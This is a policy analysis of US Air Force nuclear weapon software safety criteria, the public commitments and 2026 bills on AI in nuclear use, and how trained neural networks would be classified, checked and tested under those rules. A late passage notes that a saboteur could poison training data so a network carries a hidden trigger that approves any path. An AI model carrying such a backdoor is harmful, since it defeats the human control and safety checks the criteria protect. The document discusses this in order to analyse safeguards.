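Missile launch systems need separate unique signals for authorization, launch and prearming, and the Department of the Air Force forbids the systems to store any of these signals in directly usable form. Devices that open with a secure code must allow only a limited number of wrong attempts, so software cannot try every combination.

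### Why silence does not count as consent

The Department of the Air Force gives one example of a design to avoid, a system that prearms the weapon by itself unless the operator uses a switch to stop it. Such a system would prearm the weapon if the operator failed to respond because they were unconscious, busy or misled by a frozen screen. It would also do so if a broken wire kept the switch's signal from reaching the computer. If prearming requires a positive action instead, these faults would not prearm the weapon.

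A countdown would have the same defect. Suppose a program recommended prearming and went ahead unless the crew objected within 30 seconds. The crew could intervene, but the signal would still come from the software.

Designers apply the same principle to machines. When a program loads, for example, the system must treat the load as failed until it receives positive confirmation.

The department says designers "should avoid" systems that need human action to prevent a Critical Signal, which is weaker wording than the "shall" it uses for binding requirements. But a binding rule in the Department of the Air Force manual for whole weapon systems allows only human intent to initiate the prearm signal. A system that prearmed by default would break that rule unless officials approved a deviation.

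### Why stopping is easier than starting

Software needs two affirmations before the final step, but one action by one person must be enough to withdraw consent. The software must then cancel the signals it has sent and return to its earlier state. The Department of the Air Force requires it to finish before any irreversible event, so if release is two seconds away, a three-second cancellation fails the requirement.

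Crews can withdraw consent until launch or release. For ground-launched missiles, the Department of the Air Force sets "commitment to launch" as the limit for reversing prearming. Every missile launch control point must be able to block action on an unauthorized signal.

Software may begin safing without a human request. The Department of the Air Force treats human intent as implicit in a Safing Command and counts an unrecoverable failure as an implied wish to stop. The system should also send the command if circumstances change so that a detonation would no longer match the crew's intent. If the software detects an unauthorized change to its own running code, it must return to a safe state and stop all Critical Signals. If an error or restart corrupts the location data for the weapon or its target, the software must block arming.

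The system must attempt safing even when another protection is about to act. For example, software must try to send the Safing Command even if the weapon is about to lose power. The Department of the Air Force requires aircraft to have a backup power source that, if the main source fails, automatically provides a way to make the weapon safe and lock the release system. The aircraft must also automatically try to make a weapon safe before jettisoning it.

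Software must also give Safing Commands priority over all other commands. The Department of the Air Force considers slow processing of a Safing Command a safety problem, but not slow processing of other Critical Signals. Software must erase those other signals immediately after receiving or sending them, presumably so that a later fault cannot cause their reuse. It does not have to erase a Safing Command, since sending one twice would do no harm.

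Even under these rules, an attacker who could imitate a serious fault might trigger automatic safing and disarm the system just when the President had ordered its use.

### The "keep alive" device

A Department of the Air Force example of a computer that handles prearm consent helps explain why starting and stopping are treated differently. Suppose the computer reads the crew's consent switch and passes the result to a circuit near the bomb.

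If the computer fails before it passes on consent, the circuit stays off. The mission may fail, but the bomb is no closer to detonating. The department classifies this as a reliability problem.

If the computer passes on the crew's consent and then freezes, the circuit stays on. If the crew then turns the switch off, the frozen computer does not read the change. The bomb still receives consent that the crew has withdrawn, which is a safety failure.

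Proving that the computer will never freeze would be a large task, because the proof would have to cover the operating system, the software that runs each piece of hardware, and the timing of every job. The department suggests a simpler option, the small "keep alive" device, which turns off all the critical functions if regular messages from the computer stop.

Suppose the computer sends a message every tenth of a second and the device allows gaps of up to half a second. If the computer freezes, the device turns consent off about half a second later, whether or not the crew has touched the switch. Freezing now leads to a safe state, even though the main computer is no more reliable. The designer mainly has to prove that the small device works, which is much easier because it has only one job.

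The device can also interrupt a legitimate mission. If the computer pauses briefly and then recovers, the crew may have lost a consent they still wanted. The department says that none of its software requirements will reduce a weapon's reliability. The device doesn't contradict that claim because it is optional, but setting its time limit too short would weaken the "always" half of the always/never rule.

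The device detects only a break in the messages, so it would miss an error by a computer that misread the switch but kept sending messages on time. It would also miss a frozen consent program if a separate timer kept sending the messages, which is a good reason to make them depend on the program that reads the switch. The department recommends the approach for prearm consent and authorization, but still requires other monitoring.

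### Decisions and signals in public commitments

Public promises of human control usually concern who decides to use nuclear weapons, not who starts a signal. A system can meet one requirement and violate the other. If the President orders an attack and a program then guesses the missing part of a prearm pattern, a human has made the decision but software has supplied part of the signal. If the President approves an AI recommendation without understanding it and crews carry out the order by hand, every signal has a human origin, but it is doubtful whether a human really made the decision.

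The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This covers the warning and intelligence that come before a decision and the work of the crews who carry it out, as well as the decision itself. The review did not define "in the loop" or specify whether a person must start each action or may merely approve it.

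In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not address how an order reaches a weapon or what the weapon's software does with it, so software that automated everything after the decision would not obviously break the commitment.

Congress adopted its own policy in the defence authorization act for 2025. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the policy to the position of Biden and China, but the wording is closer to the Air Force's rules. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether through how weapon systems function, how forces validate messages from command authorities, or the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the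 President". That principle concerns what people do after the President has decided. Like the Air Force's objection to prearming by default, it calls for people to act, not merely to raise no objection.

Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, said in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision kept final authorization under human control. The enacted text does not mention final authorization. Congress worded the provision as a statement of policy, and the section contains no specific ban, approval process or penalty.

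The 2026 act appears not to have changed this policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes the act's notable nuclear provisions and mentions no rule on AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) identifies five of the act's AI provisions as particularly important, none of which specifically concerns nuclear use.

One of those five does concern human judgement. The Defense Department must notify Congress when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who points out that this wording does not require manual control. A person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The directive therefore reserves the decision to use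 the weapon for a person, but does not require a person to originate each later signal.

Two Senate bills from June 2026 would go further. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would bar the Defense Department from using AI to select nuclear targets or to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. The ban on selecting targets would keep part of the decision with people. The Air Force, by contrast, exempts aircraft planning software from safety certification because an operator supplies the intent by entering the target.

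The bill's ban on execution protects the signal and is stricter than the human-intent rules. A neural network that timed a bomb's release after the crew had consented could satisfy those rules, but it would probably violate the bill. The bill's scope would depend on which programs count as AI. The Air Force avoids that question because its human-intent rules cover both conventional programs and trained networks.

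The bill lists AI for nuclear targeting, launch and detonation among the "high-consequence" uses that a senior official may approve after testing and legal review. It does not explain how an official could approve a use that another section forbids.

Gillibrand's bill would let some autonomous weapons used in conventional defence select and engage incoming threats to a base while an operator supervises. The operator's role would be to stop an attack that the machine had begun. The Air Force tells nuclear designers to avoid this arrangement.

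Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) follows the language of the 2022 review. The bill would forbid any use of AI that removes a human from the decision-making chain for actions critical to informing and executing presidential decisions, including those to start or end nuclear use. Officials could break the ban by accident, because it would apply to outcomes as well as intentions. But the bill would protect only a human presence in the chain, and that person might do nothing except pass on a program's output. This is less demanding than requiring a person to start each signal.

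Automatic safing would probably remain lawful under Schiff's bill, because it stops a particular weapon after a fault and does not decide on the President's behalf to end nuclear use.

| Text | What it mainly protects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force design criteria | The signal | Binding on designers, with deviations possible |
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | The decision and the actions around it | Executive policy that a later administration can replace |
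| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision | Political commitment, not a treaty |
| Defence authorization act for 2025 | Weapon functions, valid orders and human action in carrying them out | Law, in the form of a policy statement |
| Defence authorization act for 2026 | No nuclear AI rule among the provisions described above | Law since December 18, 2025 |
| Gillibrand's bill | The choice of target and the execution of launch or detonation | Introduced June 2, 2026 and referred to committee |
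| Schiff's bill | A human place in the chain of decision and execution | Introduced June 8, 2026 and referred to committee |

Congress could also send either ban to the President as part of the annual defence authorization act, which it regards as a bill it must pass. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on both subjects. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 act, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

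## How the criteria would sort machine-learning components

The Air Force's public manuals have no category for machine learning, so a programme office that wanted to install a trained network would have to classify it like any other software. The relevant triggers and exceptions appear in three chapters of the Department of the Air Force's software manual, and six questions, asked in order, cover most of them.

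| | Question | If yes | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the software exempt, or outside every category the manual covers? | No check | 2.2, 3.1.5.6.2 |
| 2 | Can it start, affect or validate a Critical Signal, or stop a Safing Command? | NSCCA | 3.1.6, 5.1.2.1, 5.1.2.3 |
| 3 | Does it share memory or a programmable chip with software that can affect a Critical Signal? | NSCCA | 5.1.2.2 |
| 4 | Does it protect the weapon system from intruders or abnormal environments with no person involved? | NSCCA | 5.1.2.4 |
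| 5 | Does it supply navigation information, carry target data, test weapon-system parts, or help a person protect the system? | NSATE, unless an exception applies | 5.1.1 |
| 6 | Does it exchange data with software that needs an NSATE or NSCCA? | Regression testing after changes | 2.2.5, 5.1.3 |

An NSATE is an independent check that software meets the safety requirements, and an NSCCA adds a search for unintended actions and sabotage. The questions after the first one start with the strictest check, so the first "yes" determines the class.

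The paragraphs on checks are guidelines, and the Air Force's Nuclear Weapons Safety Branch decides each real case. The results below are therefore inferences about hypothetical components.

### Ten components and their likely checks

| Component | Likely check | Deciding paragraph | A change that would alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that fixes a missile's position from images | NSATE | 5.1.1.2 | Add an independent source of a different kind: no independent check |
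| Network that merges several navigation sources | NSCCA | 5.1.2.3 | Use its output only to block a release: no independent check |
| Terrain recognizer that can only block a release | No independent check | 5.1.1.2.1 | Use it in navigation validation: at least an NSATE |
| Intrusion detector acting alone | NSCCA | 5.1.2.4 | Get the system approved by the National Security Agency: no NSCCA |
| The same detector working with a guard | NSATE | 5.1.1.4 | Remove the guard: NSCCA |
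| Fault predictor in test equipment | NSATE | 5.1.1.3.7 | Let it only reject parts, never pass them: perhaps regression testing |
| Display assistant sharing memory with weapon controls | NSCCA | 5.1.2.2 | Move it to its own processor: regression testing |
| Fault detector that triggers safing | NSCCA | 5.1.2.1 | Let it only report to a separate safing program: perhaps regression testing |
| Maintenance forecaster with no connection to the weapon | None | 2.2 | Feed it live data from the weapon controls: regression testing |
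| Aircraft mission-planning aid | None | 3.1.5.6.2 | Let it enter targets itself: NSCCA, and a likely breach of the human-intent rules |

The criteria classify a component by where it sits in relation to the Critical Signals, so a neural network and a hand-written program in the same place would get the same check. The technique matters later, when evaluators judge whether the component passes.

The same image-recognition network, with identical parameters, could fall into three classes depending on its use. It would need an NSATE if it supplied a missile with its position, an NSCCA if it was the only thing guarding a storage site, and no independent check if it could only block a bomb's release.

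This way of sorting suits networks because an analyst can trace where a network's outputs go without understanding how the network produces them. It also lets designers reduce the checking by moving a network away from the signal path, without changing the network itself.

### Fixing a position and merging sources

Suppose a network estimates a cruise missile's position by comparing camera images of the ground below with stored images. The network supplies navigation information, so under paragraph 5.1.1.2 it should get an NSATE.

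The exception for independent sources of different kinds could remove that requirement. A camera and an inertial system, which tracks motion with gyroscopes and accelerometers, would probably qualify. Two networks that both read camera images would not, even if they used separate cameras, because both would depend on the same phenomenon and fog could blind them together.

Even without an NSATE, the network's output must pass some tests. Paragraph 8.13.5 requires the receiving software to validate messages from items that the Air Force has not certified, down to the individual bit, and to check that each value is possible. The software would reject a latitude of 95 degrees, but it could accept a position that is wrong by 10 kilometres, because that position is still a possible value.

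The program that merges the sources must then catch the error. Such programs commonly weight each source by the inverse square of its expected error. If the inertial system puts the missile at kilometre 0 with an expected error of 2 kilometres, and the network puts it at kilometre 10 with an expected error of 0.5 kilometres, their weights are 0.25 and 4. The merged position is then (0 × 0.25 + 10 × 4) ÷ 4.25, or about kilometre 9.4.

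If the network is wrong, the merged position is close to the network's wrong position, because the network's expected error was too small. A well-designed merging program would detect the conflict before merging, since the two sources disagree by 10 kilometres and their expected errors imply a typical disagreement of about 2. The program could then discard one source or withhold validation.

This is a good reason for the Department of the Air Force's stricter rule for the merging program. The program would most likely need an NSCCA even if its inputs needed no independent check.

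The rule also affects how designers would divide the work. If a single large network combined camera images and inertial readings into one position, the whole network would probably need an NSCCA. If a small conventional program merged the sources instead, only that program would need the strictest check, and the image network might need no independent check. The merging program would also be easier to analyse, because the weight it gives each source and the limit on how far they may disagree would be explicit.

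### Inputs that can only block

The criteria are less strict for a navigation input that can stop a launch or release but cannot cause one. For example, a network on a bomber might recognize terrain and block release unless the aircraft is over the planned area. The crew must still consent and every other condition must still hold, so the network only adds another condition for release.

Under paragraph 5.1.1.2.1, this network does not need an NSATE as long as the system does not also use the network's information for navigation validation. The programme office should document its reasoning when it applies for certification. If the network wrongly blocks a release, an authorized mission may fail, but that is a reliability problem. If it wrongly gives clearance, the bomber is no less safe than it would be without the network.

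The last point holds only if designers have not removed another protection because they trusted the network. Reviewers could test this by assuming that the network always gives clearance. If the aircraft still meets its safety limits, the network is an extra barrier. Otherwise, safety depends on the network, and the case for a lighter check is much weaker.

The classification also depends on what a component could block. The exception refers particularly to launch and release, so a component that could block a Safing Command would be nuclear critical.

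### An intrusion detector, with and without a guard

A network that monitors feeds from the cameras around a weapon system should get an NSCCA if it works alone and an NSATE if it works with a guard. Neither check is necessary if the National Security Agency has approved the security system, or if another government agency has done so and the safety branch accepts that approval.

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers developmental testing and evaluation, supports this kind of distinction by stating that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester when systems take physical actions without human control. If a detector locks gates by itself, no guard is there to correct its mistakes, so its builders and testers have to find them beforehand.

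But a guard may contribute less than the rule implies. Suppose the network watches 50 cameras and shows the guard only the scenes it flags as suspicious. The guard can dismiss a false alarm caused by a deer but will never see an intruder the network missed, so in those cases the network is acting alone. The manual does not specify how much human involvement is enough for the lighter check, so the safety branch would have to look at what the guard sees.

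A commercial detector in a storage building might avoid both checks. The five-year exemption for licensed software, in paragraph 2.2.2.2, counts time on the market "possibly as different versions or releases", so a company could replace the network inside its product every year and still meet the five-year condition. A long history on the market gives some evidence that users have found the serious faults in ordinary software, but much less evidence about a network the company trained last month.

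### A fault predictor in test equipment

Suppose technicians test a critical component before installing it, and a network uses the electrical measurements to predict whether the part will soon fail. Under paragraph 5.1.1.3.7, software that verifies a critical component before installation should get an NSATE. The main danger is a false pass, which would put a faulty part into the weapon system.

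The network could be limited to rejecting parts that an ordinary test had passed. Its mistakes could then waste good parts but not approve bad ones. The network might no longer count as verifying the component, although it would still share data with software that did. Paragraph 5.1.3.5 calls for regression testing when developers update test software that shares data in this way.

Under paragraph 1.4.3.2 of the weapon-system manual, the Department of the Air Force does not require certification for test equipment at a depot or intermediate repair shop if the operating unit later verifies the critical circuits before using them with nuclear weapons. This exemption works well for equipment that tests whether a circuit functions, but less well for equipment that forecasts failures, because the unit's test may show that the circuit works today without revealing that it will fail next month.

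Retraining the network would probably require another NSATE. The exemption for updates to test limits would cover, for example, raising the minimum passing score from 0.90 to 0.95. The network's parameters are also constants once training ends, but changing them alters how the score is calculated.

### A display assistant and a fault detector

A display assistant might turn a bomber's status messages into short summaries for the crew. If the assistant shares memory with the weapon controls, a bug in it could corrupt their data, so it should get an NSCCA under paragraph 5.1.2.2. If designers moved it to its own processor and gave it only a one-way feed of status data, regression testing would probably be enough.

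Isolation protects the weapon's signals, but the assistant's summaries could still wrongly show a weapon as safe. Other rules limit this danger. For example, paragraph 8.18.3.1 requires the aircraft to show weapon status on a dedicated display or in a fixed area of a larger one. The crew could check the summaries against that display, but they would have to remember to do so.

A fault detector that triggers safing also needs the strictest check, because it starts a Critical Signal. Paragraph 7.4 of the weapon-system manual requires a ground-launched missile system to attempt safing automatically when something indicates an unsafe condition. Suppose a network monitors electrical readings from such a missile and sends a Safing Command when they suggest a dangerous fault. Sending that command makes the network nuclear critical, so it should get an NSCCA under paragraph 5.1.2.1.

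This seems inconsistent with the exception for blocking inputs. Both networks can only make the weapon less ready for use, yet the terrain recognizer may need no independent check while the fault detector needs the strictest. The manual does not explain the difference. A plausible reason is that the terrain recognizer only withholds a permission, while the fault detector sends a command that must get through every time, and a component that can send commands to a weapon might also be able to send the wrong one.

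The designer could instead have the network report faults to a small conventional program that sends the Safing Command. Whether this lowers the network's class depends on what happens when the network misses a fault. If other sensors would also trigger safing, the miss has little effect. If the program relies on the network alone, it will not send the command, and reviewers could reasonably conclude that the network can prevent safing.

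### The mission-planning exemption

None of the software criteria apply to two of the ten components. One is the maintenance forecaster, which might use old repair records to predict when a bomber's fuel pumps will need replacing. It handles no weapon data, tests no weapon parts and exchanges no messages with software that does, so it fits none of the descriptions in paragraph 2.2.

The mission-planning aid is much closer to the use of a weapon. Suppose a network uses data on weather, fuel and air defences to propose a target location and a route for a bomber. The Department of the Air Force exempts it under paragraph 3.1.5.6.2 because the operator who enters the target data supplies the human intent.

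The exemption mentions only aircraft. For the Minuteman III missile, the Air Force designates the targeting program as a critical component, so the exemption would not cover a network that did the same work for a missile.

The exemption seems to assume that the operator can judge the data. An operator can compare one pair of coordinates with the order, but cannot easily redo the work behind a plan with 40 turning points and a calculated release point, so entering the plan may amount to copying it. If the network has been right 500 times in a row, the operator will also have little reason to expect an error on the next mission.

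The Department of Defense guidebook strengthens this objection by warning that "black box" software and AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. Nuclear missions are rare, so a planning network is quite likely to face untested situations. Yet the exemption relies on the user, who may know less about the network's weaknesses than its developer.

Defenders of the exemption can reply that it covers only the advice. Once the operator enters a target, other protections apply:

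- Under paragraph 8.11.4, the system must identify incorrect entries and warn the operator in time to correct them.
- The software must protect the target data as a Critical Signal.
- Under paragraph 3.5.4.4 of the weapon-system manual, an aircraft's guided weapons must not be usable against anything but authorized targets.

The crew must also consent before the weapon can be used. Crews have long relied on other people's plans without being able to fully recalculate them, so a planning network does not create this dependence.

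The reply is convincing if the authorized target reaches the weapon system by a route that bypasses the planning aid. A wrong proposal would then conflict with the order, and a person or system could detect the conflict. The reply is much weaker if staff take both the target and its authorized boundaries from the network's plan, because a bomb heading for the wrong place would then pass navigation validation. Neither manual explicitly requires the target and boundaries to come from separate sources.

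Protecting the data file would not solve this problem. Staff may carry target data to an aircraft on a memory device. If the device is rewritable, paragraph 6.3.3 requires a method of detecting tampering, such as a digital signature. A valid signature would show that nobody had changed the file after signing, but the network could still have proposed the wrong target.

### The display assistant under MIL-STD-882

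In addition to the software manual's test, the Department of the Air Force requires a preliminary risk assessment under MIL-STD-882, the military's general standard for system safety (weapon-system manual, paragraph 3.7). That standard covers software's influence on people as well as its control of machines, so the isolated display assistant can receive stricter treatment under it than under the nuclear criteria.

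Under *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), analysts start with a hazard, such as a fire in a bomber's weapon bay, and then assign the software to one of five categories based on how much control it has over that hazard. The same machine-learning assistant could fall into any of the five, depending on its job.

| Category | Meaning | A version of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls safety-significant equipment, with no planned way to detect an error and step in safely | Operates the fire extinguishers, and nothing else can act in time |
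| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Gives the crew their only fire warning |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with several independent backups | Gives one of several independent fire warnings |
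| 4. Influential | Supplies safety information, but the operator need not act on it to avoid an accident | Suggests which sensors to inspect after landing |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing relevant to safety and supplies no safety information | Helps the crew complete a travel claim |

Category 2 shows the main difference from the nuclear criteria. A display that controls nothing can be in the same category as software that operates machinery, because a missing or late warning can let the accident happen. Putting the assistant on its own processor would not change its category.

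Analysts next judge how bad the accident could be. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) has four levels of severity:

- **Catastrophic:** a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- **Critical:** permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
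- **Marginal:** an injury that costs at least one working day, moderate and reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- **Negligible:** anything less serious.

A weapon-bay fire could kill the crew, so its severity is catastrophic.

The category and severity together determine a software criticality index. The index sets the level of rigour, or how broadly and deeply developers must analyse and verify the software. Once developers finish the required tasks, analysts use the results to reassess the risk of the fire. If developers leave tasks unfinished, the hazard's risk level reflects the missing work. An official with the proper authority must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it.

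The index does not require a separate failure rate for the assistant. The Department of Defense prefers representative data on how often the accident as a whole happens, and allows estimates in words where no such data exist. A network trained on simulated fires might score very well in simulation but have no representative record from real fires.

The standard also ranks ways of reducing risk. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by safer designs, engineered safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. For catastrophic or critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone, so telling the crew to double-check the assistant would be a poor safeguard against a missed fire. A separate heat sensor with its own alarm would be better, and could also move the assistant from category 2 towards category 3.

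MIL-STD-882 could not replace the nuclear criteria. Its worst severity level begins at one death, so a fatal fall from a ladder and a nuclear explosion are in the same class. Apart from the level for eliminated hazards, its lowest probability level generally means less than 1 in 1 million, while the Air Force's limit for an accidental programmed launch is 1 in 1 trillion. It also defines a mishap as unintentional, so it is poorly suited to assessing sabotage.

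### The current edition and guidance on AI

The current edition is MIL-STD-882E, published in May 2012 and amended by Change 1 on September 27, 2023. In June 2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed that version as the most current. DeLuca and Vega, two officials in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, write in a 2024 piece also titled *MIL-STD-882E* that the change was part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians.

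The military has known since at least January 2021 that the standard needs work on AI. In *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, Green (2023), who works for the Navy but was giving personal views, said that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on machine learning. Green quoted the cover letter of a January 2021 draft of the next edition, MIL-STD-882F, which called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking" and said that software hazard analysis had long assumed that software is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input.

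A frozen network is normally deterministic, so that diagnosis does not quite fit it. If the display assistant misses a certain kind of fire, it will probably miss the same readings every time, but analysts cannot easily predict which ones. Green lists more useful things to check, including mislabelled training data, missing examples of rare events, and training that rewards the wrong result.

The 2021 draft was to include a separate criticality index for AI, but the index was unfinished. According to DeLuca and Vega, by October 2024 a technical group had found 62 gaps in the current standard, and the Air Force would prepare MIL-STD-882F if the responsible defence council approved a revision. The Air Force planned to work in increments, with MIL-STD-882G to follow.

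In the meantime, programmes must still assess hazards from AI and autonomy as part of system safety, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing. The Department of Defense says the discipline must develop further to deal with these hazards. DeLuca and Vega list new AI courses for safety engineers and a joint working group on the subject.

Green also describes a more detailed method by Bruce Nagy, a Navy engineer. Its 14 tasks cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing, and which ones developers must do depends on how much confidence the programme needs. Placing the display assistant in category 2 leaves open how to examine its trained network, and tasks like these could partly answer that question.

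## Whether a trained network could meet the criteria

A network's place in the weapon system largely determines which check it must pass. Suppose a guided missile carries a frozen network that uses camera images and inertial readings to determine whether the missile is heading for its authorized target. The network issues the navigation validation signal, so it would need an NSCCA, the strictest check. The table compares this network with rules in the Department of the Air Force software manual, and the verdicts are inferences.

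| Paragraph | Requirement | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 | Software cannot modify its own instructions | Could meet it |
| 8.15.5, 9.2.5 | No new memory after start-up, and the same memory layout on every run | Could meet it |
| 9.2 | Ada, C or C++, with reproducible compilation and execution | Could meet it |
| 8.12.2 | Commands use distinctive bit patterns | Could meet it with some conventional code |
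| 8.15.1 | No unused code, preferably shown by statement coverage | Meets it in form only |
| 4.4.3.1 | Source code is intelligible and easy to audit | Meets it in form only |
| 4.6.2 | An independent team rebuilds the software and compares the files | Meets it in form only |
| 8.2.1.1, 8.2.7 | Developers trace requirements to the lowest unit and divide the software by function | Seems to fail |
| 8.2.8 | The lowest-level parts that send Critical Signals have a single purpose | Seems to fail if the network sends the signal itself |
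| 4.6.4 | Software performs its authorized functions "and nothing else" | Seems to fail |

### Memory, languages and repeatable execution

Although a frozen network is hard to interpret, it is easy to run. Engineers usually train networks with tools based on Python, a language the department does not accept for this work. Once training ends, they can rewrite the network as a short C program with its parameters in a table of constants. The department already requires constants to be in read-only memory, so the program could not change them.

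The layers have fixed sizes, so the program can reserve all its memory at start-up. An ordinary network also does the same number of multiplications for every input, which makes its longest running time easier to predict than that of a program with many branches. This would help a network that sends Safing Commands meet the criteria, because the department requires worst-case timing analysis for such software. The department also bans random execution in such software, which would rule out a network that picks its outputs partly by chance, as many text generators do.

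Meeting the rule on bit patterns would take some extra work. If the network stores its output as a score and treats anything above 0.5 as approval, one flipped bit could turn a stored 0.4 into 1.6. Error-correcting memory, which the department also requires, would catch that flip. A conventional routine could then convert the score into a command, using a code in which flipping two bits of an invalid command cannot make it valid.

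A network's execution is repeatable only on the same kind of hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between programs that try to prove properties of networks. In some cases, an input violated a property on one machine but not on another because the machines rounded numbers differently. Evidence about the missile's network would therefore apply to only one type of processor. The department already requires a new NSCCA when developers move such software to a different type.

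### Rules that a network meets only in form

Statement coverage means running tests until every statement in a program has executed at least once. This takes many tests in a conventional program with hundreds of branches, and a hidden instruction stands out because no ordinary test reaches it. The C version of a network might have 50 statements that all run for every image, so a single test could cover them all.

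The network's decisions depend on its parameters instead. In a common design, each internal unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on. A network of 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, conceivable on/off combinations. Many can never occur, but the network applies a different formula for each one that does, and statement coverage does not measure how many of these combinations have been tested.

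An auditor could also read all 50 statements and still not know when the network approves a path. Herbert Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that everything such a system has learned is in its parameters. The department counts data files that affect a weapon's operation as software. If a programme office argued that the parameters are data and that only source code has to be intelligible, it would therefore satisfy the wording of one paragraph but defeat that paragraph's purpose.

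The independent team's final comparison has a similar gap. If the source includes the trained parameters, the team can easily rebuild the program, but this checks only that the compiler combined the C code and the parameter table correctly. To check the training, which gave the network its behaviour, the team would have to repeat it. The team could expect identical parameters only if the developer had recorded the data, the random starting values and the order of the examples, and the team used equivalent hardware. Even identical parameters would not show that the training data were sound.

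### Rules that a network seems to fail

Developers must trace each safety requirement down to the lowest unit of software, typically a function or procedure. One requirement is to withhold approval if the weapon cannot land within the target's boundaries. In a conventional program, a reviewer could trace this requirement to a routine that compares two positions. In the network, probably no separate group of parameters makes that comparison.

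The developer could call the whole network one unit and trace every requirement to it, but a reviewer would learn nothing from that. The department tells developers to break software down by functionality, which suggests it would not accept this approach. Engineers also tend to choose trained networks for tasks they can't fully describe, such as recognizing a coastline in haze, so they may be unable to write the complete and verifiable requirements that the department wants.

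The single-purpose rule is easier to satisfy by changing the design. The missile's network breaks the rule because it both interprets images and issues the validation signal. A small conventional routine could send the signal instead, after checking the network's output and the state of the weapon.

The hardest part of the criteria to meet is "and nothing else". A network's structure helps a little, because a program that only multiplies numbers and returns one score contains no instruction to erase a file or contact another computer. But reviewers can't easily rule out that the network will take the right action at the wrong time. There are about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, and any of them might make the network approve a path to the wrong city.

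A conventional program can have as many possible inputs as a trained network, but a reviewer can read the conditions for approval and find any instruction a saboteur has added. A saboteur with access to the training data could teach the network to approve every path when a particular pattern appears in the image. This would add no instructions to the code, and the behavior could involve thousands of parameters.

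Paragraph 1.5 of the Department of the Air Force weapon-system manual requires designers to make it possible to verify that a weapon system meets every applicable criterion. A programme office therefore could not exempt the network from a rule just because nobody knows how to check it. The office could ask for a deviation, but it would presumably need other evidence of safety.

### A network that keeps learning

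If the missile's network kept adjusting its parameters in service, it would fail the criteria with the first adjustment. The Department of the Air Force allows only certified configurations in the field, and the installed network would no longer match the certified one. That rule has no exception for data, so it would apply even if the developers argued that parameters are data and that the ban on self-modifying code covers only instructions.

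A network that updated itself would also break the ban on continuous delivery, because no independent team would review its changes.

Developers could still collect data in service, retrain a copy elsewhere and submit the result as a new release. Each release would be a frozen network and would need its own NSCCA.

### How many trials the limits require

Reviewers who can't read a network's rules can still measure how often it fails. Suppose it fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a perfect record, testers set this chance to 5%:

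(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials with no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The table applies this formula to some of the Air Force's limits on accidental activation.

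| Function | Limit | Trials needed with no failures | Time at one trial per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation validation | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| Arming | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| Prearming | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5 weeks |
| Accidental ignition of a missile's motor | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Nearly a year |
| Accidental programmed launch | 1 in 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 95,000 years |

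These totals are minimums. A network that fails once in 2,000 trials fails half as often as the navigation limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 28,000. If it fails once during the test, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same limit. If engineers retrain the network in response to the failure, testers must start the count again because the retrained network is a new one.

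The limit covers the whole function, including failures of other equipment, so the network can be allotted only part of it. If designers allot the network a tenth of the navigation limit, it needs 30,000 trials without a failure to show compliance at 95% confidence. That confidence level is a common convention, as the limits don't specify one. At 99% confidence, the network would need about 46,000 trials.

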